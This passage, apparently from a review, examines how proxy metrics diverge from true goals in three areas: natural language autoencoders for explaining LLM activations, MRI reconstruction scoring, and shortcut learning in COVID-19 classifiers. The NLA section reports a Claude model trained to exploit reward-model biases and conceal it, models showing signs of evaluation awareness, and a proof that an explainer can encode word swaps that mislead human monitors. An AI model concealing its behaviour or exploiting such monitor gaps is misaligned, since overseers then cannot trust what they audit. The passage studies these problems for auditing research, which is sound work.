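Confabulation and writing defects rose along with FVE. An index that averages the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be correlated, so even high correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two must go together.

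Useful information increased too. To measure it, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that differ in one respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge gave to the correct answer after reading the right explanation with the probability it gave after reading the other text's explanation. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities rose from about 0.6–1.1 nats at the start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. The increase came mostly from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more, and partly from the right explanation helping more. We would expect this if the explanations were becoming more specific, and more specific explanations also contain more claims that can be wrong.

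One passage in the data gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly says that the text gives a person's real name, but it gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Reconstruction can reward such errors. Suppose an activation from a passage on Korean history is (3, 1). The reconstructor produces (1, 1) from the true but vague claim "this is a history text", which gives a squared error of 4. It produces (3, 2) from the false claim that the passage quotes a certain Korean king, which gives an error of 1. The false claim earns more reward because its reconstruction is closer to the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which reconstruction depended on a claim's wording although its content was false.

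### Some audit scores peak early

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, three for each of four versions of the method. Their tests resemble auditing tasks more closely. One measures whether the explanations reveal when a book was written, and another measures whether they reveal a secret word the model has learned to hide.

Every score improved sharply in the first 100 training iterations. After that, detection of the secret word kept improving for most of training, but scores for identifying a book's period, and the method a model uses to solve a maths problem without writing out its steps, declined while the reconstruction reward was still rising. This is divergence in the strict sense, and it began at different times for different uses. An auditor looking for secret words would therefore want to train for longer than one studying mental arithmetic.

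Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an explanation has limited room, so details that help reconstruction replace details that help an auditor. They also tried rewarding truth directly. For 50 extra iterations at the end of training, a language model judge rewarded correct claims and penalised false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with no meaningful loss on most other tests. But when they applied this reward throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged. The judge's score is itself a proxy, and the verbaliser can avoid false claims by claiming very little.

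### An NLA that starts from false descriptions

If true explanations gave better reconstructions, training should correct an NLA that starts with false ones. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B. For the initial supervised training, they had Claude write descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. One text was about a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After reinforcement learning, they had another Claude model judge the claims in the NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts.

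| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here "plausible" means true of the text. The false-start NLA almost caught up with the normal one in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The two NLAs were almost equally good by FVE, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In the normal run, reinforcement learning made the explanations less truthful.

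Zhang and Turner offer two explanations, which could both be right. First, a few true details may be enough for reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose initial supervised training included only the final part of each description, which concerns that last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary regularly with the text, so the reconstructor can learn to decode them. For example, if the verbaliser always wrote "Portugal" for texts about Spain, the reconstructor could learn that "Portugal" means Spain.

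A side experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the supervised start. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 iterations. Training can therefore remove text that doesn't help reconstruction, so the false claims that survived probably did help a little.

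The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training run on it, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. Zhang and Turner point out that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, with 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details judged correct. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either NLA in their experiment. This shows that FVE isn't useful for ranking NLAs by truthfulness across models, though it can't show that lower FVE makes explanations more truthful, because the models differ.

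### Correct information that earns no reward

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true statements, even with the best possible reconstructor. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Correctly explaining that the activation is horizontal rules out two of the four possibilities.

The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1. Suppose it guesses (1, 0). Without the explanation, the squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. With the explanation, it is 0 or 4, which also averages 2. Every other guess gives the same average, because the two remaining possibilities are opposites and cancel out. More generally, the smallest possible expected error is

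2 − 2 × (length of the average activation, given the explanation)

An explanation can therefore raise the expected reward only by changing this average. Including "horizontal" in the explanation leaves the average at zero, so it does not raise the verbaliser's expected reward.

Lek and colleagues' remedy, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each number turns it into (0.55, 0.5). Without an explanation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about equally likely, so the best estimate is roughly (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to less than 0.01. Over the whole range of noise levels, the explanation adds about log 2 nats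 to the total reward, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

The table compares the standard method with Flow-NLA, using the checkpoint with the highest average utility late in each run.

| | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
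| Gemma, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA kept confabulation near or below its level at the supervised start and lost little useful information, although for Qwen and Apertus it was slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer or refuse. Most of the claims that the judge could check were unsupported. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't check claims against the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward. The four-direction example explains why the old reward misses some information, but not why the new one should produce fewer false claims.

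### The case for using the explanations anyway

Defenders of NLAs can accept most of these results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims are usually related to the text. For instance, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. An auditor who concluded only that the model was processing Korean history would have been right.

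They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words). Auditors can use this to judge claims without knowing the answer in advance. However, the repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbaliser writes all the explanations and may repeat its mistakes.

The strongest evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an auditing exercise. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford paper. AI agents then had to find out why the model behaved oddly, such as by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably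 do. They also beat the baseline when every agent could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case.

The advantage disappeared when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional paper's findings. Agents did well in that setting without an NLA. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The test used one model with a planted flaw, so it can't show how often NLAs would find flaws that arose by accident.

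Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age or native language, or the period of a book, using 32 wordings of the question. With nearly all of them, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The explanations gave it information that it couldn't normally report. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the explanations, so an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the NLA for this task.

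### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction to test explanations at all. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't explain what the activation does in the model's computation.

In their example, the explanation is that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the activation, and the claim about softening bad news describes its role. If the words are enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the description of its role doesn't change the score. Replacing that description with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only to the extent that the new wording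 changes the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to show that the score tracks truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of those claims were about the text, not the model's reasoning. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, which is what we would expect if the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text rather than to whether it is true. On this view, true claims score best because they tend to be the most closely related to the text.

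Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about tests of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. NLA explanations showed signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these ten the model never mentioned it in writing. The signs became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model's activations towards awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model responds to the difference between tests and real use. But a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

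The argument is convincing about what a reconstruction score can prove, but it doesn't show that descriptions of a model's reasoning are usually wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" and converted the edit into a change in the activation, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld respond that the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, supports the explanation here.

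*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves part of the argument, that a high reconstruction score can't guarantee that people will understand an NLA's explanations correctly. Any NLA can be modified so that its verbaliser swaps words according to a fixed rule, such as writing "Spain" for "Portugal" and the reverse, and its reconstructor undoes the swap before reading the text. The reconstructions and their scores stay exactly the same, but a person who reads the explanation now learns something false. As Denamganaï acknowledges, the proof doesn't rule out that high scores and correct understanding go together in the NLAs that training actually produces.

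Denamganaï tested Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on just under 100 conversations each. A language model judge read the explanation of one activation and had to pick a true account of the conversation from among up to eight false ones, each with one or two altered claims. In some cases the judge could find the true account from the wording alone, so Denamganaï took its score with another conversation's explanation as the baseline and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the right explanation closed. For Qwen, the score rose from 0.563 to 0.615, which is 12% of the gap. For Gemma the figure was about 25%, while reading the conversation itself gave 92–100%. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen.

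This matches the prediction that NLAs identify activations better than they describe them, but the test is hard. It uses a single activation near the end of a conversation, and a simple classifier that read the activation directly also recovered few of the details, so some of them may not have been in the activation. The test also depends on the kind of detail that the inventors of NLAs tell auditors not to trust.

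A further experiment is harder to dismiss because it concerns the model's processing. Denamganaï put a hint before multiple-choice questions and asked whether the hint had caused the model's answer, which can be checked by running the model again without it. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little about its influence. Bazzani and Mossing had also found that explanations did not get better at revealing a hint's influence after the first 100 iterations. They suggested that the activations might contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least in the models and position tested, the information was present and the verbaliser's explanations omitted it.

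### Different true objectives

Part of the disagreement is about what the explanations are for. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". By that standard, which Šekrst and Geld also apply, an explanation must correctly describe what the model is doing. By the technical paper's standard, it need only give an auditor leads to follow up. An explanation that contains a false name fails the first standard, but the error may waste only a few minutes of an auditor's time.

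Lek and colleagues, like Zhang and Turner, mostly measure whether claims are true of the text. This is the easiest standard to check, but it is only a proxy for a correct account of the model. In the auditing exercise, explanations sometimes mentioned the fictional Oxford paper in response to ordinary, unrelated prompts. A judge comparing the explanation with the prompt could count this as a confabulation, although it was the most valuable thing the NLA revealed. Conversely, a verbaliser that copied the prompt would make no false claims about it but would reveal nothing about the model.

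The evidence supports using NLAs as a source of leads if auditors can check them. Checking is hard in the cases that matter most. Auditors can inspect training data to explain a reply in the wrong language, but they have no record of what a deceptive model intended. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting claims about a model's reasoning separately from claims that merely identify the activation, and testing a sample of them with the method used in the rhyme experiment. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, auditors should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can apply the change to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This would catch some false claims, but only those that predict behaviour researchers can provoke and observe.

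## Image reconstruction: error scores compared with what clinicians see

Medical images are easier to check than text explanations of activations, for which auditors often have no ground truth. A biopsy or a slower scan can show whether a lesion exists. The true objective is a correct diagnosis, but developers mostly train and compare reconstruction models by how closely their images match a reference image.

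A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes a long series of measurements, each a weighted sum over the whole slice, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. Skipping measurements shortens the scan. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects about a quarter of the data. Many different images fit these fewer measurements, so a model trained on earlier scans picks a likely one.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The images (5, 5), (10, 0) and (2, 8) all fit perfectly. A model could erase or invent a lesion by moving brightness from one pixel to the other, and checking its output against the measurement would not reveal this. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that the same is true of any accelerated scan. The check covers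 only the measured part of the image, which shrinks as acceleration increases.

### What the usual scores compute

Developers usually make the reference image from a full scan, discard some of the measurements, and compare the model's reconstruction with the reference. *Mean squared error* (MSE) is the squared difference between the two, averaged over all pixels. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) converts it to decibels, where L is the highest possible brightness:

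PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² ÷ MSE)

Halving the MSE raises PSNR by about 3 decibels (dB).

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the images in small windows. If the two versions of a window have mean brightness μx and μy, variances σx² and σy², and covariance σxy, then

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] ÷ [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the division stable. The final score is the average over all windows, and a perfect copy scores 1. All three scores are fidelity proxies, and none gives extra weight to a lesion.

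### One pixel that the data cannot settle

Suppose a pixel either contains a lesion (1) or does not (0), with equal probability, and the measurements contain no information about which. The table compares three models.

| Model's output | Mean squared error | Share of displayed lesions that are false | Share of real lesions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | no clear answer | no clear answer |
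| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | half | half |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | none displayed | all |

An output of 0.5 has the lowest possible squared error, because it misses by 0.5 either way, but it looks like neither a lesion nor healthy tissue. The random model produces only realistic pixels, but it has twice the error, and half the lesions it shows are not there. The model that always outputs 0 has the same error as the random one, but it invents no lesions and misses every real one. Developers could not tell from the error alone whether a model invented lesions or missed them all.

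### The perception-distortion theorem

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that this conflict between error and realism is general. The paper calls the average error *distortion* and measures realism by how closely the distribution of a model's outputs matches the distribution of real images. If the original image can't be recovered with certainty from the data, each level of distortion limits how realistic the outputs can be, and this limit stays the same or tightens as distortion falls. The theorem covers every distortion measure, including SSIM, so a better error score would not remove the conflict.

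The trade-off between error and realism can be calculated exactly in the one-pixel case. If a model outputs 0 or 1 at random in a share q of cases and 0.5 in the rest, its mean squared error is 0.25 × (1 + q). Someone shown either a real pixel or the model's output, with equal chance, can tell which it is with probability at most 1 − q/2. Raising q from 0 to 1 therefore makes the outputs indistinguishable from real pixels but doubles the error.

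Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. A model can achieve perfect realism at that error by sampling images in proportion to their probability given the data. The tradeoff between error and realism matters only for models already close to the limit, and a poor model can still improve both at once.

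A reconstructed image can have low error or be realistic and still show the patient inaccurately. Realism in this sense doesn't depend on the patient, since a model could ignore the scan and return a random real image of someone else, and that image would be perfectly realistic.

### Hallucinated detail

Researchers call realistic detail that is absent from the true image a *hallucination*. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) studied how hallucination relates to realism. They measured a model's uncertainty by the spread of its errors, using entropy power, which equals the variance if the errors in a single pixel follow a normal distribution. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because the data do not fully determine the image, and Cohen and colleagues proved that a perfectly realistic model has at least twice that minimum.

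Suppose that, given the data, a pixel's brightness is normally distributed with a variance of 4. A model that outputs the mean has errors with the same variance. A model that instead draws a realistic value from the distribution adds another 4, so its errors have a variance of 8. When Cohen and colleagues compared methods for filling gaps in images, the more realistic methods also produced more hallucinations.

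The theorem concerns the spread of errors, not the number of false lesions, and some of the extra error may be harmless texture. Running a generative model several times can also show its uncertainty. In the one-pixel case, two random draws disagree half the time. However, Mai and colleagues point out that a model may be confident in the region where it has removed a lesion, so repeated runs can miss the error.

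### Lesions too small to change the score

Real images have millions of pixels, which makes the problem worse. Mai and colleagues calculated how much PSNR would change if a model erased a lesion:

PSNR change = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Here f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 mm³ is nearly 6 mm across, large enough to see on an ordinary clinical scan, but it fills only about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if r is 100, PSNR changes by only about 0.03 dB. For a microbleed of 5 mm³ at the same r, the change is less than 0.002 dB, too small to show in a PSNR reported to two decimal places.

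These figures are calculations that assume uniform error across the rest of the brain. They show that PSNR could miss such an erasure, but not how often models erase lesions.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

A public competition run by Facebook AI Research and New York University provided an early comparison of image scores with expert judgement. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes 19 submissions from eight groups. The organisers used SSIM to choose three finalists in each of three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on 18 brain scans by how well they showed the abnormality, using the full scan as a reference.

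In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists, but small differences in SSIM meant little. Two teams in the fourfold track averaged 0.960 and 0.959, and the radiologists preferred the team with the lower score. The radiologists also disagreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.46 in the fourfold track, 0.39 in the eightfold track, and 0.78 on the unfamiliar scanners, where the finalists' SSIM scores were further apart.

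The radiologists nevertheless found invented structures in images with high SSIM. One model drew a false blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples nearby. Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. Some models made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which may be more dangerous because a reader has no reason to look more closely. All five finalist teams had trained their models on SSIM or a close variant of it.

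Reproducing details of no diagnostic value also raised SSIM. The reference images contained noise in the empty air around the head, and one team lost about 0.3 points of SSIM by setting this background to nearly zero. In the previous year's challenge, an entrant had trained a separate model to put the noise back.

### Finding disease in accelerated scans

In the fastMRI challenge, radiologists judged how well an image showed an abnormality that they could also see in the reference. A stricter test is whether they can find disease for themselves. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with eight experienced radiologists and scans from 120 patients, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The team simulated faster scans by discarding data from full ones, then reconstructed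 the images with a learned model.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | Full scan | Threefold acceleration | Sixfold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, standard (T2-weighted) images only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, with unaccelerated diffusion images added | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
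| Radiologists' rating of overall quality (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
| SSIM | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Estimated accuracy fell as acceleration rose, but the radiologists' opinion of the images did not. They rated images from threefold accelerated scans as significantly sharper and less noisy than those from full scans. An expert's impression of image quality is therefore also a proxy for accuracy.

The fall in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the study doesn't show that sixfold acceleration is harmless, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. The reference standard may also favour the full scans. Of the 95 patients counted as free of significant cancer, 71 were classified that way because radiologists had seen nothing suspicious on the original full scan, not because of a biopsy.

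Other kinds of scan can also look better without being more useful. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, a study of suspected stroke, radiologists scored the contrast between grey and white matter at 4.07 with a learned reconstruction and 3.34 with an older method. Their diagnoses did not improve, and the neuroradiologists reported more false positives in the control group. In *Deep learning-based time-of-flight (ToF) enhancement of non-ToF PET scans for different radiotracers*, four readers rated several versions of each scan. For the tracer FDG, the version rated highest for image quality (4.82 out of 5) was rated lowest for the visibility of faint lesions (3.55). The lesion ratings reflect the readers' opinions of visibility rather than the number of lesions they found.

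Such tests matter most for generative methods but are rarely done on them. In the review by Mai and colleagues, 39% of the studies on generative methods mentioned hallucination or similar instability, but only about 11% included any assessment by readers. These assessments are often ratings. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, two neuroradiologists rated image quality, but their ratings cannot show whether a plausible detail is real. One rated scans from 80 patients and gave the accelerated images significantly higher marks on several measures. The other rated scans from 21 patients and found only one significant difference, in signal-to-noise ratio, which favoured the standard images.

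### When scores and diagnosis move together

Image scores are most informative when the methods differ a lot, the reference image is clean, and the damage that lowers the score also hides what the reader is looking for. In *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists’ diagnostic confidence*, Pryde, Rioux and colleagues (2025) showed how important the last condition is. They took brain scans from 16 stroke patients and two healthy volunteers, simulated up to sevenfold acceleration, and reconstructed the images with compressed sensing, an older method that doesn't use a trained model. Three neuroradiologists looked for acute stroke, graded the extent of chronic damage, and rated their confidence in each answer.

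For chronic damage, SSIM correlated with confidence at 0.50, and four other image scores correlated about as strongly. Chronic lesions are faint and diffuse, so the artefacts that lowered the scores also hid the lesions. For acute stroke, the correlation with SSIM was only 0.05. The neuroradiologists were right every time, at every level of acceleration, even as the scores fell. This was probably because they also had unaccelerated diffusion images, where acute strokes stand out.

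Better-looking images can also help radiologists find disease. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers searched for tumours that had spread to the brain. A newer reconstruction method raised their average detection score from 0.797 to 0.842. The gain seems to have come mainly from fewer false positives, because no reader's sensitivity changed significantly.

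When the reference image is poor, better reconstructions can get lower scores. *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) reports on a heart-imaging challenge in which some reconstructions looked better to radiologists than the reference. For these images, SSIM fell as the radiologists' ratings rose.

### Measures designed for a task

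Task-based assessment measures how well an observer, either a person or a program, can use the images for a job such as detecting a lesion. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction Methods for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography* (2026) describes a standard program, the *Hotelling observer*, which makes the best possible linear decision from the means and covariances of the pixel values.

A denoiser can reduce squared error while making a lesion harder to detect. Suppose a lesion makes one pixel in 1,000 brighter by 2 units, and every pixel has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A denoiser halves the noise standard deviation but also shrinks the lesion to 0.5 units. Measured against a noise-free reference, the MSE falls from 1 to about 0.25, a 6 dB gain in PSNR. But the ratio of the lesion's added brightness to the noise standard deviation falls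 from 2 to 1. An observer who knows which pixel to check, and sees one image with the lesion and one without, would pick the right image 92% of the time before denoising and 76% afterwards.

*Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) found a milder version of this in simulated brain scans. A learned reconstruction greatly improved the usual scores but did not improve detection of a small added signal. Processing can't add information about a lesion beyond what the measurements contain, so a cleaner image doesn't help an observer that already uses all of that information. People don't use all of it and may see more once the noise is removed, which could explain the result for brain tumours. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) therefore measures how much information about the task a given class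 of observers can extract.

Program observers need a specified lesion and a statistical description of the background, so they are little help with unexpected errors. Mai and colleagues found no program observers in the 263 studies they reviewed, though their search terms did not name these methods.

Other measures are designed to detect hallucinations directly. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares small patches of the output with the matching patches of a reference image, at different levels of detail, so that a local mismatch isn't averaged away. The paper uses this method to detect hallucinated features in CT and MRI. The method requires a reference image, which a hospital won't have for a new patient who gets only the fast scan.

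Automatic detectors also need labelled examples, and experts often disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluGen* (2025) avoids this disagreement by adding artificial hallucinations of known types to images. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) suggests penalising models during training when a detector finds hallucinations, which would make the detector another proxy under optimisation pressure.

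### What reader studies cannot show

Reader studies provide the most direct evidence in this field, but few exist. Mai and colleagues found that only 18 of the 263 studies recorded both an image score and a reader's assessment on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between such a score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of learned brain reconstructions. The count of 18 comes from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true number may be higher.

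Most reader studies are also too small to detect rare errors. If a model erased or invented a lesion in one scan out of 200, a study of 18 scans would have a 91% chance of including no such error, and a study of 120 scans would have a 55% chance. Mai and colleagues describe a comparison of a two-minute brain scan with a ten-minute one in 66 examinations. The main diagnosis matched in 65, and readers rated overall diagnostic quality about the same. In the remaining case, a tiny possible stroke was less visible on the fast scan, perhaps partly because that scan had thicker slices. The average ratings did not reveal this case, but one case is too few to estimate a rate.

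Researchers also choose which cases the readers see. The fastMRI organisers favoured subtle abnormalities for the fourfold track and obvious ones for the eightfold track, so their results can't predict performance on ordinary patients. Mai and colleagues judged the risk of bias from patient selection to be high in 23 of 57 reader studies. They judged the risk from the reference standard to be high in 16 of the 57, for instance because the comparison images themselves determined which lesions counted as real.

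Many studies collect clinicians' opinions of images instead of diagnoses. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), two radiologists graded images for quality and for whether they would support a diagnosis. A reader who has nothing to compare an image with can give a convincing hallucination high marks. A biopsy can expose the error, but even the prostate study could not observe harm to patients, because it simulated the faster scans afterwards and the patients' doctors had used the full scans.

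## Classifiers tested outside the data they were tuned on

A classifier outputs a label, such as "COVID-19" or "harmful", which is easier to check than a reconstructed image or a text explanation. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train several models on the rest, and keep the one that scores best on the part they set aside. This *held-out* score estimates how well the model will do on more data from the same source. In *external validation*, researchers test the chosen model on data from another source, such as a different hospital. They may also score subgroups separately, or edit the inputs to see whether the predictions change.

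Medical studies usually report AUC, which the prostate study called AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't show how many the model misses or wrongly flags at the threshold a hospital uses.

A model can get a high AUC through *shortcut learning*, or relying on a cue that predicts the label only in the original data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, and 10 of 1,000 from hospital B do. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives every image from A one score and every image from B a lower one, has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled images but 0.5 within either hospital.

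*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* measured this effect in real data. Ranking X-rays from two hospital systems only by the pneumonia rate of the system they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on the same test images but 0.815 on images from a third system.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

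Early in the pandemic, many research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical model and trained it on two datasets. The first was built in the usual way, from 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The second used only images from the Valencia region of Spain, but the positives and negatives still came from separate collections. In both datasets, anything that identified the collection therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

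The models did almost perfectly on held-out images from their own dataset and much worse on the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The models lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less able to learn accidental patterns, did no better. The task might also have differed, because published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while a patient with a positive laboratory test can have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

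They then looked for the shortcuts in three ways:

1. *Saliency maps* estimate how much each pixel affects the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.
2. An image generator learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but it often changed the side markers and image borders too. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.
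3. The researchers edited images by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

In the marker test, the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.99% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the model's only cue. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted probability significantly.

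External validation alone would not have exposed every shortcut. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. A classifier that relied on position would therefore keep part of its score at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much each cue contributed to the external score.

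Later work supports the explanation for these 2020 results. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published detectors that had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and found that they could not separate the classes in realistic hospital data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast alone helped predict the label in COVIDx, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, comes from the same project as the Spanish positives that DeGrave and colleagues had combined with negatives from elsewhere. This suggests that combining collections can create shortcuts that neither has alone, though the later study tested only for sharpness and contrast. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on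 chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the architecture had made little difference, while better data had made a large one.

### Models that differ only outside the test set

Models could score very well on the COVID-19 datasets by using the collection's marks, so most well-trained models would probably share the fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that are equally good on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

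Suppose every positive training image has cloudy lungs and a certain marker, and every negative image has neither. A model that uses the lungs and a model that uses the marker both score 100%. Whether training produces the first or the second may depend on something as arbitrary as the network's random initialisation, and you can't tell from the held-out data which one you have.

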